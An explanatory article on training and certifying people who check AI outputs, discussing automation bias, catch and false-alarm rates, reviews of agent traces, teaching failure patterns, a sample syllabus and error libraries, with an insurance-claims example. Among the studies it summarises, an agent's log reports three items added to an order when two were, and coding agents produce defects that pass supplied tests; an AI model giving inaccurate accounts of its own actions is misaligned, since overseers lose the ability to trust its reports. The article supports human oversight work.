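# Training and certifying people who check AI outputs for errors

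## What output reviewers do and how their accuracy is measured

An output reviewer is a person who checks individual outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and accepts, corrects, rejects or escalates each one. Few people have this title. Reviewers include claims handlers who read AI-drafted letters before they are sent and programmers who approve AI-written code. Training teaches reviewers to find the mistakes that a particular system makes, and certification tests whether they can do so on cases whose right answers the examiner already knows.

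A system auditor, by contrast, examines an AI system, or the organisation running it, against a standard or a law. For example, an insurer might use an AI system to draft decisions on claims. The output reviewer reads a draft refusing a claim for water damage, checks it against the policy and the photographs, and decides whether the refusal should go out. The system auditor checks whether the insurer tested the system before using it, keeps proper records and gives claimants a way to appeal. The insurer can pass this audit even if its reviewer lets a wrong refusal through.

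Suppose this reviewer checks 500 drafted decisions in a forty-hour week, which allows a little under five minutes for each. If 1% of the decisions are seriously wrong, the reviewer has to find about five errors a week among 495 sound decisions.

### Why experience alone teaches the job poorly

Reviewers learn little from doing the job. When one output in a hundred is wrong, a new reviewer may wait weeks to see a second example of the same mistake, and rarity also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. A miss, meaning a wrong output that the reviewer accepts, usually stays unknown, so a reviewer who misses all five errors in a week has much the same impression of their work as one who catches them. The claimant may never appeal, and an appeal may go to someone else months later.

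The reviewer also sees the AI's answer before forming a view of the case, which can lead to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A claims reviewer who follows wrong advice and agrees that an exclusion applies when it does not makes an error of commission. One who never opens the surveyor's report because the AI's draft did not mention it makes an error of omission. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but it takes up some of the time the AI saves.

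Long professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The AI was simulated and had a high error rate, so the drop in accuracy may be a different size in a clinic.

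General training about AI does not guarantee protection against its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower than those given error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show how much the programme helped.

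Among the experiments that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collects, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online crowdworkers with no stake in the answer. Professional reviewers may therefore do better than typical laboratory participants. But Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias even though they were professionals reading the kind of image they read at work.

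A reviewer's working week lacks deliberate practice, which is repeated work on tasks chosen to correct specific weaknesses, with feedback on each attempt. The original definition came from the training of musicians, and Ericsson and Harwell (2019) restate its conditions in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. A qualified teacher works out what the trainee could improve, sets a goal that the trainee can picture, and assigns an exercise that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated, revised attempts. Doing one's job as the demands come in counts as "naïve practice".

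Researchers dispute how much of the variation in performance deliberate practice explains. An influential meta-analysis put it at 14% overall and below 1% in the professions. Ericsson, who helped coin the term, and Harwell excluded studies that did not meet their criteria and got 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement. Neither side's figure comes from people checking AI outputs. Still, a reviewer who makes 500 decisions a week without being told the correct answers is doing naïve practice by any definition, even after many years.

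### Four outcomes and two numbers

A review can end in four ways. If the output is wrong, the reviewer either flags it (a catch) or accepts it (a miss). If the output is correct, the reviewer either accepts it or flags it (a false alarm). The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged. In the claims week, the catch rate is calculated from five decisions and the false-alarm rate from 495.

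Plain accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers' performance when errors are rare. If 1% of drafts contain errors, a reviewer who accepts every draft unread is right 99% of the time.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing how people detect things under uncertainty, turns the two rates into two more useful numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer separates wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of how readily they flag. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging, so a higher value means fewer flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to people checking AI work.

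d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, and proportions below one half give negative values.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10% for experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13, and c = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28), or about 0.72. A d′ of 0 would mean that a reviewer could not tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a c above 0 means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

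The table puts this reviewer into the claims week beside two imaginary colleagues.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 5 | Sound decisions flagged, of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as above | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 50 |
| Equally able, readier to flag | 71% | 29% | 1.13 | 0 | 3.6 | 142 |
| Flags 44% of drafts at random | 44% | 44% | 0 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 218 |

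An employer who looked only at catch rates would promote the reviewer who caught 71%, even though that reviewer is no better at telling good drafts from bad and sends back 92 more sound decisions each week. That employer would also see no difference between the 44% reviewer and the one who flags at random. Peh and colleagues conclude that scoring only catches rewards suspicion, so tests should also include true but surprising statements that a careful person would not flag.

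Working conditions can shift reviewers' criterion without changing their ability to tell errors from correct outputs. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People flagged fewer figures when they also had to type in the correct one. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy barely changed, which is roughly the pattern a rise in c would produce. Participants favourable to AI missed more errors, while sceptics raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the sceptics' extra false alarms would reduce their overall accuracy far more.

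No value of c is right in itself. The best setting depends on prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong, and on what each outcome is worth. In the formula that Peh and colleagues give, a reviewer should flag an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one:

β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

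For the insurer, the first fraction is 99. If the stakes in a wrong decision are 99 times those in a sound one, β* is 1 and the reviewer should lean neither way (c = 0). The reviewer with d′ of 1.13 and c of 0.72 is using a threshold of e^(c × d′), or about 2.25, which suits stakes of about 44 to 1. An insurer cannot tell whether its reviewer flags too much or too little until it has worked out what a wrongful refusal costs.

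A reviewer who catches all five errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which gives 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%. With so few errors, weekly catch rates also vary widely by chance. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 44% will catch none of five errors about one week in eighteen, and four or more about one week in eight. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors got through, so nobody can calculate the catch rate. Measuring it requires cases with a reference answer, which is an agreed correct judgement against which to score the reviewer.

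Even a well-measured catch rate is an average over different kinds of error. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of figures with typos such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A claims reviewer could likewise catch nearly all arithmetic errors but miss many errors in how policy exclusions were applied.

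### Checking the record of an AI agent

An AI agent's work takes more checking than a letter does. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites or editing files, and often leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of what it did and why. In principle, a reviewer can use the trace to find the step that went wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants ran tasks with the agent and checked the results as they went. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a youth price and estimated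 one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right figure. In another task, the log showed three items added to a pizza order when the browser had added two, and the participant believed the log.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each format on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. In their explanations, participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step.

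The last study compared the original display with a redesigned one that linked the checklist to the relevant lines and screenshots. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task, close to what the claims reviewer has, and half the answers they checked were wrong. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful gain. Confidence rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 with the old display to 4.82 with the new one on a seven-point scale.

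The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none with the new display. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced any difference between the displays. But nothing in the results suggests that the new display made people better at catching errors.

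Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced where such checking fails. Their 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks supplied. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, so laziness does not explain the unfixed defects. In 23 cases that checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases people tested something the task actually required, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant. For 34 of the 43 unfixed defects, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

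In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example, may miss this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund reveals it because the balance should be zero. The participants who stopped at the supplied checks took a shortcut that professionals also take. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers overseeing coding agents assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

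Even when a display shows the evidence, the reviewer has to know which evidence would expose an error and how to read it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, fixing defects was related to skill in the programming language but not to experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. After participants saw how their first three solutions had fared, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the set-up. It still suggests that training might help reviewers in a way that a clearer display did not.

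## Deciding what reviewers should be taught

Course design should start with a job analysis, which lists the decisions a reviewer makes, the evidence available for each, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. For the claims reviewer, part of the analysis might look like this.

| Decision | Evidence | Cost of missing an error | Cost of flagging a sound draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover the loss? | Policy wording, surveyor's report, photographs | The claimant loses money the insurer owes, or the insurer pays money it does not owe | A claims handler reworks the case while the claimant waits |
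| Is the amount right? | Invoices, policy limit, excess | An over- or underpayment, usually small and correctable | A few minutes of recalculation |
| Does the letter give the real reason? | Draft letter, case notes | The claimant appeals on the wrong grounds, or never appeals | A rewrite |
| Does the case need a specialist? | Signs of fraud, injury or hardship | The case goes through without proper scrutiny | An hour of the specialist's time |

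The costs show where teaching time is most valuable, and they are needed to work out how readily a reviewer should flag possible errors. The evidence column can reveal problems that training cannot solve. For example, reviewers cannot check a draft against the surveyor's report if their screen does not show it.

The next step is to ask why a reviewer would get each decision wrong. Someone who approves an AI system's wrongful refusal of an insurance claim may not understand the policy exclusion, may not know that the system tends to misapply it, or may never have opened the surveyor's report. The first cause calls for teaching the subject, the second for teaching how the system fails, and the third for teaching review procedure.

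### Subject knowledge

Reviewers need enough subject knowledge to recognise a wrong answer that looks reasonable. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed most of the errors involving the reporting rules, although the rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Weak subject knowledge also caused false alarms. One of the AI's figures was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. To see that it was right, they needed to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

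Expertise helps less than an employer might hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Reviewers are most useful where they know something the AI does not. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage shrinks as models improve. An insurer should therefore spend less training time on general insurance law, which a current model probably knows well, and more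 on last month's change to the policy wording or the company's way of handling disputed surveys.

### Review procedure

People who are good at a job do not automatically know how to oversee a machine doing it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with twelve people who had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups later described this as inefficient, and one participant blamed the layout of the answers for a return to "old habits".

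After discussion, participants suggested skimming most answers and concentrating on unusual ones and those with zero or full marks. The researchers did not measure whether this would catch more errors, and it could lead reviewers to find errors in only one direction. One participant had looked mainly at answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but correcting a full mark can only lower it. A claims reviewer who checked only refusals would never find an overpayment.

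A claims reviewer should spend some time forming a view before seeing the draft, but doesn't have time to redo every case. The procedure has to specify which steps the reviewer works out independently, which documents to open every time, and when to stop and escalate. For example, the reviewer might read the surveyor's report and decide whether the policy covers the loss before opening the draft, then only check the arithmetic. Participants in the workshops said they struggled to act as overseers partly because they knew so little about the system, so reviewers need to learn the system's weaknesses along with the procedure.

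### Choosing failure patterns

A failure pattern is a description of a kind of case on which a given AI system is often wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns to teach:

coverage = wrong outputs that match the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that match the pattern ÷ correct outputs that match it

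Suppose the insurer has reference answers for fifty weeks of drafts, or 25,000 drafts, of which 250 are seriously wrong. Two hypothetical patterns might have these figures.

| Pattern | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses water damage as gradual wear | 80 | 320 | 80 ÷ 250 = 32% | 80 ÷ 320 = 0.25 |
| Converts an invoice from a foreign currency | 20 | 10 | 20 ÷ 250 = 8% | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 |
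| All drafts, for comparison | 250 | 24,750 | 100% | 0.01 |

The water-damage pattern deserves more teaching time than the currency pattern. It accounts for almost a third of all errors, and each one deprives a claimant of money. It is also harder to handle, because four out of five of these refusals are correct and the reviewer has to find the ones that are not. The currency pattern is a stronger warning, since two out of three drafts that match it are wrong, but it comes up less than once a week, and the insurer could have someone recalculate every such payment.

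Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, meaning that the AI is wrong in at least one of every three attempts. With that minimum, the insurer would discard the water-damage pattern, its largest known source of errors. The researchers accept that lower ratios may matter when the stakes are high or the system is usually accurate. Because 1% of the insurer's drafts are wrong overall, it makes more sense to compare each pattern's ratio with the average, and a ratio of 0.25 is about 25 times the average. This comparison still rules out very broad patterns such as "complicated claims", which might cover most of the errors but also thousands of sound drafts.

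The error ratio also affects how readily the reviewer should flag a draft. The first fraction in the formula for the flagging threshold, β*, is one divided by the error ratio, so it is 99 for drafts in general and 4 for water-damage refusals. If the stakes are still 99 to 1, β* falls from 1 to about 0.04, so the reviewer should send back a water-damage refusal unless the evidence is about 25 times as likely to come from a correct draft as from a wrong one.

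About eight of these refusals arrive each week. Spending an extra five minutes on each would take 40 minutes, or roughly five seconds from each of the other 492 drafts. That is worthwhile if it catches most of the 1.6 errors a week that occur in these refusals. However, if the two patterns do not overlap, 60% of the errors lie outside both. Reviewers who learned only the patterns might check less carefully the drafts where most of the errors are.

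Patterns also go out of date when the insurer changes its AI model. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five kinds of problem that met their threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only one for the newer GPT-4o. They also compared automatic ways of finding patterns. The most successful was to give a language model all the wrong answers and ask what the questions had in common. Its descriptions often came close to the known patterns, while those from a more elaborate clustering method tended to omit important details. A claims handler should check any generated description against real drafts before teaching it.

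### Does teaching failure patterns work?

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built the first complete version of this kind of training. They recorded when people relied on an AI system and how well people did without it. An algorithm then grouped similar cases where people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did, and a language model described each group in words. Trainees learned the resulting rules before working with the AI.

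The training raised the accuracy of people and AI together by 5.2% on a task of spotting traffic lights in unclear images. It had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. Showing people the rules' recommendations during the task without training made them less accurate. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, trainees had to work out the patterns from examples. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. A trainer should therefore state the pattern in words and check that trainees have understood it.

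Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy on the questions was the wrong measure for the language-model task, because someone may realise that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied the descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 experiment and made the same decisions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect.

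The gain was uneven across subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures on questions about general facts rose from 13% to 87%, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, and also fell on anatomy and statistics. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not fit them. A claims reviewer who had been taught about water damage might make the same mistake by distrusting every refusal that mentions a leak. Training should therefore include cases that resemble a pattern but fall outside it.

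The sample was small, with twenty people drawn from doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online crowdworkers but dropped them after a pilot in which several gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. The second test repeated the first and there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The study also could not show whether people would recognise the same patterns in new questions.

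The measure is a bigger problem for output reviewers. Participants predicted whether an AI would fail before seeing its answer, whereas a claims reviewer has the answer and must decide whether it is wrong. Predicting failures helps the reviewer decide where to spend time, but it does not show that the reviewer will find the error. Overall accuracy is no better a measure when errors are this rare. A training experiment for reviewers should compare the catch rates and false-alarm rates of trained and untrained groups on new cases, which neither of these experiments did.

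### General AI literacy and scepticism

Many organisations will be tempted to offer a short introduction to AI instead of training tied to a particular system. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a similar approach on 36 Estonian school students in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. One group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other group read only the text's general opening. Each student then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

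Students who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong suggestions, against 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct suggestions, against 19.1%. If each rejection counts as a flag, these averages give a criterion of 0.15 with the full text and 0.51 without it, and a sensitivity of 0.37 with it and 0.73 without. Students who read the full text were more willing to reject suggestions but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Their lower sensitivity may be chance in so small a sample. But if a claims reviewer's false-alarm rate rose by the same amount, the insurer would have to rework about 88 more sound drafts a week.

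Longer teaching with practice has given better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. They learned why language models make mistakes, then practised judging answers and revising their questions. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved science problems using a chatbot and a set of suggested questions to ask it, some of which left out important information. When pupils used an incomplete question, those from the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

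The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also took far longer than reading the Estonian text. Still, the pupils had practised the tested skill on different material, whereas the Estonian students had only read about it.

Reviewers should also be taught how to question the AI. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that instruction in AI literacy and prompting improved an AI's advice but did not stop users' own mistakes from spreading into its answers. If a claims reviewer asks, "This is gradual wear, isn't it?", the system may agree only because the reviewer suggested it. A neutral question about what the surveyor recorded is safer, but the reviewer still needs to check the answer against the report.

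Advice on how to question an AI is not enough when people lack subject knowledge. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people tips such as asking for specific facts and testing each possible answer separately. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and participants knew that the AI was usually right. After talking to it, they answered 71% of the questions correctly, whereas accepting its original answers would have scored 75%. Participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, online research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even wrong ones. The experiments used the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the second one suggests that "do your own research" is not an adequate procedure for reviewers.

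Some people seem to bring a useful scepticism to the job. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, so lack of effort may not have been the main problem. The researchers measured attitudes but did not change them. TRR 318, a research centre based at Paderborn University, reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried to encourage distrust in two image-classification experiments. This did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

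People who distrust AI in general may also lose that distrust when they face a particular decision. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had supposedly received 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which parts of the work were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

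When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if they believed the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated the increase at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Teachers therefore corrected lenient mistakes less fully than harsh ones, whoever they believed had made them, but the AI label made their marks less accurate only when the mistake was harsh.

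These teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this distrust had not made them more vigilant. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain. Each teacher judged only one piece of work, with a checklist that made the right mark easy to find. Real marking is less clear-cut, and the effect there could be larger or smaller.

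Wrongly refusing an insurance claim is like marking a student's work too harshly. A reviewer could be good at catching wrongful payments and still miss wrongful refusals, so trainers should score the two separately. This would be more useful than telling reviewers to trust the AI less.

### A sample syllabus

The following course takes 24 hours, or about three working days. No experiment has tested this division of time, and the targets are starting points for the insurer to adjust. All the test cases should be new to the trainee.

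| Unit | Hours | Measurable objective |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cover and exclusions | 6 | Decides 20 claims without an AI draft, matching the reference answer and citing the right clause in at least 18 |
| Review procedure and escalation | 4 | Reviews 20 drafts in 100 minutes, opening every required document and escalating every case that meets the rules |
| What the AI system can and cannot see | 1 | For ten claim files, identifies every document that the system did not read |
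| Recognising failure patterns | 3 | Sorts 60 drafts by pattern, including lookalikes that match none, with at least 54 correct |
| Checking drafts that match a pattern | 5 | Catches at least 8 of 10 wrong drafts and flags no more than 2 of 10 sound ones |
| Finding errors outside the patterns | 4 | Catches at least 7 of 10 wrong drafts, split equally between refusals and payments, and flags no more than 2 of 20 sound ones |
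| Deciding how readily to flag | 1 | Uses the insurer's costs and their own results to work out whether they flag too much or too little |

Experienced claims handlers could skip the first unit if they pass its test. The general explanation of the AI system gets only an hour because reading about AI helped the Estonian students so little. The units on failure patterns get eight hours because reviewers have to practise both recognising a risky draft and finding what is wrong with it. The test sets are too small to certify anyone, but a trainer can use them to see who needs more practice before moving on. When the insurer changes its AI model, it should check the failure patterns again and retrain reviewers on any that have changed.

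## Building a library of known AI errors

An error library is a maintained collection of AI outputs with reference answers, which trainers use for practice and testing. It includes correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so trainers can also measure false alarms.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected errors made by AI agents and recorded the category, location, evidence, description and impact of each. An insurer needs similar fields and several more, as in this invented record.

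| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Claim for £4,200 of damage to a kitchen floor, with policy wording, surveyor's report, photographs and plumber's invoice |
| AI output | Letter refusing the claim as gradual wear |
| Reference answer | Pay £3,950 (the loss less the £250 excess) |
| Evidence | The surveyor's report says a pipe joint failed suddenly; clause 4.2 of the policy covers sudden leaks |
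| Adjudication | Two of three experts independently chose payment; a fourth confirmed it after reading the plumber's invoice |
| Error type | Misapplied exclusion: sudden leak mistaken for gradual wear |
| Severity | High: the claimant would lose £3,950 |
| Origin and model version | Natural, from an appeal; drafting model 3.1 with the February 2026 instructions |
| Difficulty | Hard: 5 of 12 trial reviewers caught it |
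| Matched correct output | Refusal of a similar claim where the leak was several years old |
| History of use | Trial in May 2026; in the examination set since June; nine candidates have seen it |

### Collecting natural errors

Natural errors are mistakes that the AI system made in ordinary work. Reviewers' corrections are the easiest to collect, but they include only errors that somebody caught, so a library built from them will probably be too easy. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that looked for mistakes in ChatGPT's code, compared bugs that people had already spotted in ChatGPT's answers with bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose. The bugs people had spotted were less severe and easier to find.

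Complaints and appeals reveal errors that reviewers missed, though few claimants complain about an overpayment. Experts have to find the rest by re-checking drafts that a reviewer accepted. A reviewer with a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10% accepts about 448 drafts a week, of which 2.8 are wrong. An expert would have to re-check about 160 of these drafts to find one error, which takes over 13 hours at five minutes each.

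An AI critic can narrow the search for errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read its critique found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much in only 6% of cases. However, an insurer that relied on a critic alone would collect only the errors that AI is good at finding, so experts should also re-check some drafts at random.

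A system fault can supply many errors at once. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions by child-welfare call workers who had seen wrongly calculated risk scores. Comparing those scores with the correct ones allowed the researchers to study even the errors that no worker had noticed. Similarly, if an insurer discovers that its AI used last year's policy wording for a week, it can redraft that week's claims using the current wording and compare the results.

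### Making errors where natural ones are scarce

When a system is too new to have a history of errors, or a serious error is too rare to collect, an expert can insert an error into a sound draft. For CriticGPT, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

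Errors created for a test are often too obvious at first. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The first set was too easy to separate good tools from bad ones. Deleting information as well as inserting mistakes produced harder errors, and all seven errors that every tool missed were deletions. One deletion removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. In a claims letter, the equivalent might be leaving out the claimant's right to appeal. Litvak tested software, so human reviewers may not find omissions equally hard to catch.

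Some deliberately inserted errors are easy to spot because the edit is clumsy. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people judged 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. They rated 34% as not fitting the neighbouring sentences and 8% as obviously AI-written. Reviewers who practise on such cases may learn to spot clumsy editing rather than the errors themselves. If a colleague can pick out the insurer's edited drafts without opening the claim files, the edits need more work.

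Even if each error in a library is convincing, the mix of error types may not match the mix in real AI outputs. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted differed considerably from ChatGPT's natural errors, and CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Human reviewers might do the same. *Aegis* (2025) used a program to insert errors into the records of AI agents. Its collection differed from two natural collections by no more than natural collections differ from each other. A realistic mix therefore seems possible, though this comparison does not show that a reviewer would find each error believable.

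| | Natural errors | Made errors |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The system really made them, but the recorded ones are mostly those that people can catch | They may read oddly or come in the wrong proportions |
| Control | Experts have to work out what went wrong, and one draft may contain several errors | The expert chooses the type and size of the error and knows exactly what changed |
| Supply | About five a week in 500 drafts, some of which nobody notices | As many as experts have time to write and check |

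*To Err Is Human* (2025) used both natural and artificial errors to test an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers. People checked the mistakes it reported in 60 published papers to measure how often its warnings were right. Nobody knew how many natural mistakes the papers contained, so the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into other copies of papers to measure the tool's catch rate. An insurer should likewise use natural errors where it can and artificial ones to fill the gaps. If it records whether each error is natural or artificial, it can check whether reviewers do equally well on both.

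### Settling the reference answer

At least two experts, and preferably three, should judge each claim independently before they see the AI's draft. Another expert should then read their reasons and the evidence and make the final judgment. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used a similar procedure to label 536 failures of AI agents. All three initial annotators fully matched the final answer in 35% of cases, and none did in 19%. A full match required the same fault categories and location, so some mismatches were partial. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that nobody had proposed and removed 16 that all three had supported.

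Each record should cite evidence for its answer that a later expert can check, because a majority of experts can be wrong. In the teaching-video study by Dong and colleagues, one narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A reference answer based on their votes would have counted the AI's correct observation as an error.

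The experts' first, independent answers are also worth keeping. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified which agent had caused a failure and at which step. Their first answers scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed the cases until they agreed on every one. This later agreement is weaker evidence of correct answers than it looks, because people can persuade each other of a wrong answer.

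Experts may also disagree because the error types are vague. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail. Three experts labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on a similar scale after about ten hours of discussion over 15 traces.

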